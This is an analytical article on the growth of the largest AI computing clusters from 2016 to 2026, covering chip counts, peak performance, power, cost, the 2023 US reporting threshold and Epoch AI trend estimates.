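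Inflection, an American AI company, announced that it would build a cluster of 22,000 H100s with NVIDIA and CoreWeave. Inflection and CoreWeave had already developed the 3,584-GPU cluster used for the June MLPerf record. In August, *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read post on the chip shortage, said that Inflection's chief executive would have $1 billion of GPUs online "soon". But when Inflection announced Inflection-2 in November, it said it had trained the model on 5,000 H100s. It never announced that all 22,000 were in service, and in March 2024 most of its staff left for Microsoft.

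### 50,944 TPUs in 199 pods

In November 2023, Google ran a training job on more chips than any H100 cluster had. The job used 50,944 TPU v5e chips in 199 pods, according to *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023). The TPU v5e was a cheaper chip than the TPU v4, with a 16-bit peak of 197 trillion FLOP/s, a fifth of an H100's. Together, the chips had a peak of 1.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, equal to about 10,100 H100s. The job used 3.5 times as many chips as Eagle had, with only 70% of its peak performance.

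Google gave each pod of 256 chips its own copy of the model and divided every batch among the pods. Inside a pod, the chips split the model's parameters among themselves and exchanged them over direct links. Traffic between pods used the ordinary data-center network. The whole cluster had 73,400 terabits per second of capacity within pods, 1,270 between pods and 1 to the storage system.

The slower links between pods were enough for data parallelism. The largest model in the test had 128 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 256 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. If the pods sum their gradients in a ring, each pod sends about 512 gigabytes per batch. Google Cloud lists 6.4 terabits per second of network bandwidth per pod. At that rate, the transfer takes about 0.64 seconds.

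Storage was a bigger problem. A saved state of the largest model was 1.5 terabytes, and by default every pod loaded its own copy. For 199 pods, loading these copies, about 300 terabytes in total, would have taken 40 minutes. The engineers changed the software so one pod read the state from storage and sent it to the others over the faster network, which in principle cut the time to about 16 seconds. Reading training data also slowed the job once it reached 64 pods, and the engineers fixed this by letting only some of the servers read from storage.

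The full cluster reached 5.32 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second with 8-bit integers, 27% of its 8-bit peak. The best 16-bit utilization on a single pod was 67%. The tests and number formats differed, so the gap doesn't measure only the utilization lost to scaling.

The job was a scaling test, and Google did not use it to train a finished model. Anantharaman calls the hardware a "cluster" but does not say whether all 199 pods were at one site, which the design would not have required.

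### Gemini Ultra

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family it announced in December 2023, using "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators owned by Google across multiple datacenters", according to the Gemini technical report. The report does not give the number of chips or the number and locations of the data centers.

Google divided the work among pods much as it had for PaLM, but the pods were now spread across several data centers. It wrote that its network was fast enough for all of them to stay synchronized by exchanging updates after every batch. Distance adds little delay to these exchanges, since light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber.

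A run of this size also had to recover quickly from failures. Google kept copies of the model's state in the memory of several groups of chips, so a failed group could copy the state from a working one instead of reading it from storage. Google reported that the share of time spent on useful training rose from 85% to 97% after this change.

Outside estimates put the run at around 55,000 TPU v4s, the equivalent of more than 13 full pods. The number depends heavily on assumptions. A common outside estimate of Gemini Ultra's training compute is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the run lasted 100 days at 40% utilization, it needed about 53,000 chips:

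5 × 10<sup>25</sup> / (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 × 2.75 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 53,000

At 50% utilization, the answer falls to 42,000. Google disclosed neither the duration nor the utilization, and the training compute is itself an estimate.

If 55,000 is right, the chips had a combined peak of 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, slightly more than Eagle's. But we can infer little from this about the size of Google's largest site, because the chips could have been spread evenly over several campuses or concentrated at one, with a few pods elsewhere. "Multiple datacenters" could even mean several buildings on the same campus, which would count as a single site. Up to 2022, the size of the largest cluster had limited the size of a training run. After Gemini, a company with good enough links between its sites could train a model on more chips than any one site held.

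### A reporting threshold for clusters

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required owners of very large clusters to report them to the US government, with their locations and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
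- a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them;
- its theoretical maximum was at least 10<sup>20</sup> integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order did not specify a number format. An owner using the 8-bit peak of the H100, the highest of its ordinary ratings, would reach the threshold with about 50,500 GPUs:

10<sup>20</sup> / (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 50,500

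In 16-bit, it would take twice as many. The computing equipment for 50,500 H100s would need about 64 MW, roughly twice as much as the equipment for one of Meta's 24,576-GPU clusters.

None of the known clusters of 2023 came close in 8-bit arithmetic:

| Cluster | 8-bit peak (operations per second) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 cluster (estimated) | 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 16% |
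| Google's 199 TPU v5e pods | 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 20% |
| Eagle | 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 28% |
| Each of Meta's H100 clusters | 4.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 49% |

The order also did not specify whether "theoretical maximum" included sparsity. With sparsity, each of Meta's clusters would have had a capacity of 9.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, 3% below the threshold.

The order's reporting rule for clusters covered only those in a single data center, which left a gap for training runs spread across several sites, like Gemini Ultra's. A company could have connected several clusters, each just below the threshold, and trained one model on all of them without reporting any. A separate rule partly closed this gap by requiring reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, wherever the chips were.

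In July 2024, xAI started up a cluster in Memphis for up to 100,000 H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics. At full size, it would have a peak of about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> 8-bit operations per second, twice the reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

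## How fast the largest cluster grew from year to year

Between the end of 2016 and the end of 2023, the peak performance of the largest known AI cluster grew about 1,200-fold, an average of 2.7-fold a year. Most of the growth came in 2017, and the record did not change in 2019 or 2020.

The table shows the largest known machine at a single site at the end of each year, ranked by peak 16-bit performance. If a government machine ranked first, a separate row shows the largest machine owned by a company.

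| End of | Owners | Largest known machine | Chips | Peak (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s) | Growth in the year | Power (MW) | Chip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All and companies | SaturnV | 992 P100 | 0.021 | – | 0.35 | Confirmed |
| 2017 | All and companies | Facebook's research cluster | 22,000 V100 | 2.75 | 130 | about 10 | Confirmed, date uncertain |
| 2018 | All | Summit | 27,648 V100 | 3.46 | 1.3 | 13 | Confirmed |
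| 2018 | Companies | Facebook's research cluster | 22,000 V100 | 2.75 | 1.0 | about 10 | Confirmed, date uncertain |
| 2019 and 2020 | All | Summit | 27,648 V100 | 3.46 | 1.0 | 13 | Confirmed |
| 2019 and 2020 | Companies | Facebook's research cluster | 22,000 V100 | 2.75 | 1.0 | about 10 | Confirmed, date uncertain |
| 2021 | All | Sunway OceanLight | about 108,000 processors | 5.95 | 1.7 | unknown | Estimated |
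| 2021 | Companies | Fire-Flyer 2 | 10,000 A100 | 3.12 | 1.1 | about 3 | Confirmed |
| 2022 | All | Frontier | 37,632 MI250X | 14.4 | 2.4 | 40 | Confirmed |
| 2022 | Companies | Google's Oklahoma hub | 32,768 TPU v4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | about 15 | Confirmed, date uncertain |
| 2023 | All and companies | Either of Meta's H100 clusters | 24,576 H100 | 24.3 | 1.7 (all), 2.7 (companies) | about 31 | Confirmed, date probable |

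The power figures are only roughly comparable. SaturnV's is a measured average, Summit's is a peak draw, and Frontier's is a capacity. The rest are calculations, and of these only the one for Google's hub includes cooling.

SaturnV leads in 2016 partly because TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer that year, had no 16-bit arithmetic. The Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint began receiving P100s in late 2016 and may already have passed SaturnV by the end of the year. It eventually had 5,300 of them. Even if all of these had been in place in 2016, its peak would have been about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, and the record would still have grown nearly 30-fold in 2017.

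The entry for Facebook's cluster is the least certain and affects the growth factors most. If the company added its V100s gradually after 2017, part of the 130-fold jump happened in later years.

For 2021, Pilz and colleagues list OceanLight at 5.95 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s and count its processors as AI chips, though with some doubt. Without OceanLight, Summit would lead for a fourth year in a row, and the performance of the largest cluster would not grow in 2021 but would grow 4.2-fold in 2022.

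The 2023 figure depends on whether either of Meta's two H100 clusters was in service by December 31. If neither was, the record for all owners stayed at Frontier's 1.44 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, and the record among company-owned clusters rose only 1.6-fold, to Eagle's 1.43 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

### More chips or faster chips

Each rise in the record combines a change in the number of chips with a change in the peak performance of each chip. The next table omits OceanLight, whose processors are hard to compare with GPUs.

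| Step | Change in chip count | Change in peak per chip | Change in total peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaturnV to Facebook's cluster | × 22 | × 5.9 | × 130 |
| Facebook's cluster to Summit | × 1.26 | × 1 | × 1.26 |
| Summit to Frontier | × 1.36 | × 3.1 | × 4.2 |
| Frontier to Meta's H100 cluster | × 0.65 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

Meta's H100 cluster had 11% fewer chips than Summit but seven times its peak performance, so all the growth in the record between 2018 and 2023 came from faster chips.

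A sevenfold rise over five years works out to about 1.5 times a year, which is ordinary for supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues cite a growth rate of 1.45 times a year in the 64-bit performance of the top machine on the TOP500 list between 1994 and 2023.

The record among company machines, by contrast, grew by only 13% from the end of 2017 to the end of 2021, and then almost eightfold in the next two years. Much of that later growth was catching up with Frontier, which was still well ahead of every company's machine in 16-bit arithmetic at the end of 2022.

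### How the starting point changes the rate

An average rate of this kind depends only on two machines and the time between them:

annual growth = (final peak / initial peak)<sup>1/years</sup>

A large machine at the start gives a low rate, and a small one gives a high rate.

| From | To | Years | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaturnV, end of 2016 | Meta's H100 cluster, end of 2023 | 7 | 1,200 | 2.7 |
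| Facebook's cluster, end of 2017 | Eagle, end of 2023 | 6 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Summit, end of 2018 | Meta's H100 cluster, end of 2023 | 5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's V100 machine, late 2019 | GPT-4 cluster, April 2022 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's V100 machine, May 2020 | GPT-4 cluster, April 2022 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

The last two rows differ because Microsoft's executives have dated the V100 machine to both 2019 and 2020. The rate also depends on the outside estimate of 25,000 A100s for the GPT-4 cluster. If the cluster had 20,000, the growth from late 2019 would be 1.9 times a year.

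Facebook's cluster and Eagle are better evidence of how much computing power companies had at one site. The two OpenAI clusters are more useful for measuring growth in the machines behind leading models, because each trained such a model, whereas Facebook's ran mostly small experiments.

The number format matters as well, especially in 2022:

| Machine | 16-bit peak (10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) | 8-bit peak (10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) |
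|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 cluster (estimated) | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Google's Oklahoma hub | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Frontier | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Eagle | 14.3 | 28.5 |
| Either of Meta's H100 clusters | 24.3 | 48.6 |

The GPT-4 cluster was the largest known machine at the end of 2022 when measured by 8-bit performance, 8% ahead of Frontier. It ranked third by 16-bit performance, behind Frontier and Google's hub.

Measuring each machine in its fastest number format also raises the growth rate. Summit's V100s were fastest in 16-bit, while the H100s in Meta's clusters run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. By this measure, the record grew 14-fold from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023, or 1.7 times a year instead of 1.5. The difference comes from a single doubling spread over five years, and repeating it would require a still shorter format.

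### Epoch AI's trend for the ten largest machines

The study by Pilz and colleagues depends less on individual machines because it fits a trend to many of them. Of the 825 entries in their dataset, they removed:

- 99 that fell outside their definition or that they excluded for other reasons;
- 92 possible duplicates;
- 36 that were not clearly at a single site;
- 15 whose existence they rated as less than likely;
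- 113 that were still plans.

That left 470 machines, of which 389 started operating between January 2019 and the end of February 2025. The researchers then kept only the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest, by peak 16-bit performance, when they started.

Growth at a constant rate forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A regression finds the line that best fits the points:

log<sub>10</sub> *P* = *a* + *bt*

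Here *P* is a machine's peak, *t* is its starting date in years, and the regression estimates *a* and *b*. The peak grows by a factor of 10<sup>b</sup> a year. The estimated growth of 2.5 times a year corresponds to a *b* of about 0.40, or a doubling every nine months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak performance | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
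| Peak per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| 16-bit peak, company machines only | 2.7 | 2.5–2.9 |
| 16-bit peak, public machines only | 1.9 | 1.6–2.2 |

These rates are consistent with one another. Multiplying the growth in the number of chips by the growth in peak performance per chip gives 2.6, and multiplying the growth in power by the growth in performance per watt gives 2.7. Peak performance per chip rose faster in these machines than in AI chips generally, whose 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 1.38 a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to the leading clusters using the best chips available.

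The cost figures are the roughest. The researchers usually calculated them from public chip prices, adding fixed allowances for servers and networks and subtracting a 15% discount for large buyers. They expect a machine's true cost to be within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. These errors affect the growth rate less if they are similar from year to year.

#### Why the trend is steeper than the record

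The trend of 2.5 times a year is much steeper than the record's growth of 1.5 times a year between 2018 and 2023, partly because the study has a later end date. It includes xAI's Colossus, which by March 2025 had eight times the peak performance of one of Meta's H100 clusters. From Summit in June 2019 to Colossus in March 2025, the record grew 57-fold, or 2.0 times a year.

The rest comes largely from how the regression treats older machines. It counts each machine once, at the date it started. Summit started in 2018, so it affects the ranking of later machines but isn't one of the 57 points. All the machines that entered the top ten in 2019 and 2020 were smaller than Summit, which makes the line start low and rise steeply. Extrapolating back from Colossus at 2.5 times a year gives a peak of 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in January 2019, a fifth of Summit's.

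Pilz and colleagues left out the earlier years because they had too little data. They searched the period from 2016 to 2018 with about 80% fewer search terms, only to find out which machines were in the top ten at the start of 2019. They think including the older machines would probably lower the growth rate for chip counts. They also could not tell whether the large machines they found from 2017 and 2018 were the biggest until 2021, or whether they had missed bigger ones.

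The 2.5 figure is therefore a good summary of how quickly new top-ten machines grew between 2019 and early 2025, but a poor guide to the record before 2023. Its narrow confidence interval reflects only the scatter of the 57 machines around the line, and does not account for errors from missing machines or the choice of starting year.

### Why training runs grew faster than clusters

Training compute grew faster than the clusters did. Pilz and colleagues cite compute for the largest training runs growing by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI now puts the growth for frontier language models since 2020 at a factor of about 5 a year, with an interval of 4 to 6. Both rates are well below the tenfold a year in OpenAI's "AI and Compute".

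Longer runs account for most of the difference. The largest runs became about 1.4 times as long each year, while the peak performance of the leading company machines, measured in each machine's fastest number format, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. Together, these give a growth factor of about 4.2 a year (3.0 × 1.4).

As a further check, Pilz and colleagues estimated the peak performance that the largest runs needed. It grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, compared with 3.0 for the company machines. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18).

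GPT-3 and GPT-4 show the same pattern more sharply, if the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (estimated) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the cluster (FLOP/s) | 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 6.2 |
| Length of the run (days) | 15 | 95 | 6.4 |
| Utilization | 20% | 34% | 1.7 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 68 |

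This assumes each run used its whole cluster. If GPT-3 ran on 5,000 GPUs for a month, the growth in run size was twice as large and the growth in duration half as large, with the same total.

Developers can't extend their runs indefinitely, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the length of the largest runs keeps growing 1.4 times a year, they would last about 16 months in 2030. If runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow faster to keep training compute rising at the same rate.

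### Could missing machines change the answer?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. It includes 20 to 37% of NVIDIA's H100s and H200s and 8 to 16% of its A100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Coverage by company ranges from 43% of Meta's chips to none of Amazon's. The researchers left out Amazon's offer of 20,000 H100s because the company had not said whether the chips were on one campus.

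Low coverage of the total is less of a problem for a list of the largest machines, because companies get more attention for announcing their biggest cluster than for announcing smaller ones. Google is the main exception, because it rarely says where its TPUs are.

A TPU v4 pod has a peak of 1.13 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so we can calculate how many pods Google would have needed on one campus to take first place:

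| End of | Machine to beat | TPU v4 pods needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Summit | 4 |
| 2021 | OceanLight | 6 |
| 2022 | Frontier | 13 |
| 2023 | One of Meta's H100 clusters | 22 |

Google had eight pods in Oklahoma and dozens in total by 2023. It is quite plausible that Google had four or six at one site in 2021, and possible that it had 13 in 2022. To rank first by 2023, Google would have needed a large part of its fleet on one campus, unless it also had many newer TPUs there.

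There is direct evidence that Google's sites can be larger than the published record. The 2025 study lists one of Meta's clusters of 24,576 H100s as the largest in June 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than three times as much computing power on August 11, 2024, equivalent to 80,000 H100s. The estimate doesn't show when Google passed Meta, but a campus of that size takes many months to fill.

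#### The effect on growth rates

A missing machine changes a single year's growth much more than a long-term average. If the true record at the end of a period was *k* times the known one, and the starting figure is correct, the annual growth factor over *n* years is multiplied by *k*<sup>1/n</sup>. For example, if Google had a site with twice the peak of Meta's H100 cluster at the end of 2023, growth for that year would double from 1.7 to 3.4, but the average since 2018 would rise only from 1.5 to 1.7. If the true record was also twice the known one in 2018, the average would not change.

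Epoch AI's trend has the same protection. Missing nine machines out of ten need not bias the slope if the missing share stays about the same and the known machines are typical in size. China offers a partial test, because the market research firm IDC publishes yearly totals for the country's 16-bit computing power. Pilz and colleagues compare these with their own:

| Year | Dataset (FLOP/s) | IDC (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
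|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 7.50 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.55 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 12% |
| 2022 | 3.46 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.60 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4.17 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7.25 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 20% |

Over the four years, the Chinese total grew 1.9 times a year in the dataset and 1.8 times a year according to IDC. The two sources agree much less closely for single years. In 2024, the total grew 3.5-fold in the dataset and 1.7-fold according to IDC. The comparison covers total computing power in one country, so it supports the method but doesn't test the ranking of the largest machines.

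Known training runs provide another check on the dataset's coverage. For 12 of the 25 largest runs known by March 2025, the dataset includes a machine that was used for the training or plausibly could have been. Of the 13 models without a match, only GPT-4 Turbo came out before 2024. This is reassuring about coverage up to 2022, but less so for 2023, when developers were probably already training some of the models they released in early 2024.

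#### Late disclosure

Facebook announced its V100 cluster late, and including it changes the history of company clusters from apparently steady growth to one enormous jump, a plateau and a late recovery. At the end of 2020, outsiders would have named NVIDIA's Selene as the largest company machine, with a peak of 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. If Facebook's cluster is left out, growth averaged 2.9 times a year from SaturnV to Selene and 2.5 times a year from Selene to Google's Oklahoma hub.

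Shorter delays do less harm. If every starting date in the dataset is late by the same few months, the trend line shifts to the right but keeps the same slope. In a year-end table, though, even a short delay can put a machine in the wrong year, as with Meta's H100 clusters.

### From tens of megawatts to a gigawatt

Growth has been faster since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the electrical power record since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold growth a year. These rates come from the newer dataset on data centers, which covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power by September 2026. They don't revise the trend for 2019 to 2023, because they cover a later period.

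The largest cluster has also exceeded the 2025 study's forecast. Pilz and colleagues extended the earlier trends and projected that the leading machine would be equivalent to 500,000 H100s in June 2026 and would need a gigawatt of power in June 2027. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site was already equivalent to about 760,000 H100s by May 28, 2026.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, used by the AI company Anthropic, was the first to pass one gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a rise from 910 to 1,037 MW there on October 19, 2026. The 127 MW increase was about four times the power of all the computing equipment in one of Meta's H100 clusters. The campus's total power, including cooling and electrical losses, had passed a gigawatt earlier, since 910 MW of equipment needs almost 1,100 MW at the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Amazon.

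SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis followed within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put it at 946 MW on November 6. Epoch AI now ranks it first, at 1,246 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third, at 824 MW.

| | One of Meta's H100 clusters, end of 2023 | New Carlisle, late 2026 | Colossus 2, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of computing equipment (MW) | about 31 | 1,037 | 1,246 |
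| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 24,576 | 818,000 | 1,475,000 |
| H100 equivalents per MW | about 790 | 790 | 1,180 |

In three years, the largest site's electrical power grew 40-fold and its computing power 60-fold, or by factors of 3.4 and 3.9 a year. Most of this growth came from using more electricity. Colossus 2 gets only 1.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt as Meta's H100 cluster did, and New Carlisle gets no more than Meta's cluster did. Efficiency contributed more than added power to the earlier growth from Summit to Meta's cluster, when power rose 2.4-fold and performance per watt rose about threefold.

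The cost rose along with the power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in one of Meta's clusters cost about $900 million. Epoch AI estimates the cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion, including land and buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributes about $30 billion of a typical $44 billion cost per gigawatt to computing hardware. At that ratio, the hardware at New Carlisle cost about $27 billion, thirty times as much as the hardware in Meta's cluster.

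These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily be below a gigawatt. Elon Musk wrote on November 29 that a new link to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, would add almost another gigawatt to the electricity supply at Colossus 2. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the utility had not confirmed any amount.

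A campus in the newer dataset is also defined more loosely than a cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, and a site may be used to serve users and train several models at the same time. Under this rule, Meta's two H100 clusters would count as one site if they were in neighboring buildings, and the increase in power would be 20-fold instead of 40-fold.

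Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then equivalent to about 370,000 H100s, could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Colossus 2 now has four times that capacity, enough for about 90 such runs a month.
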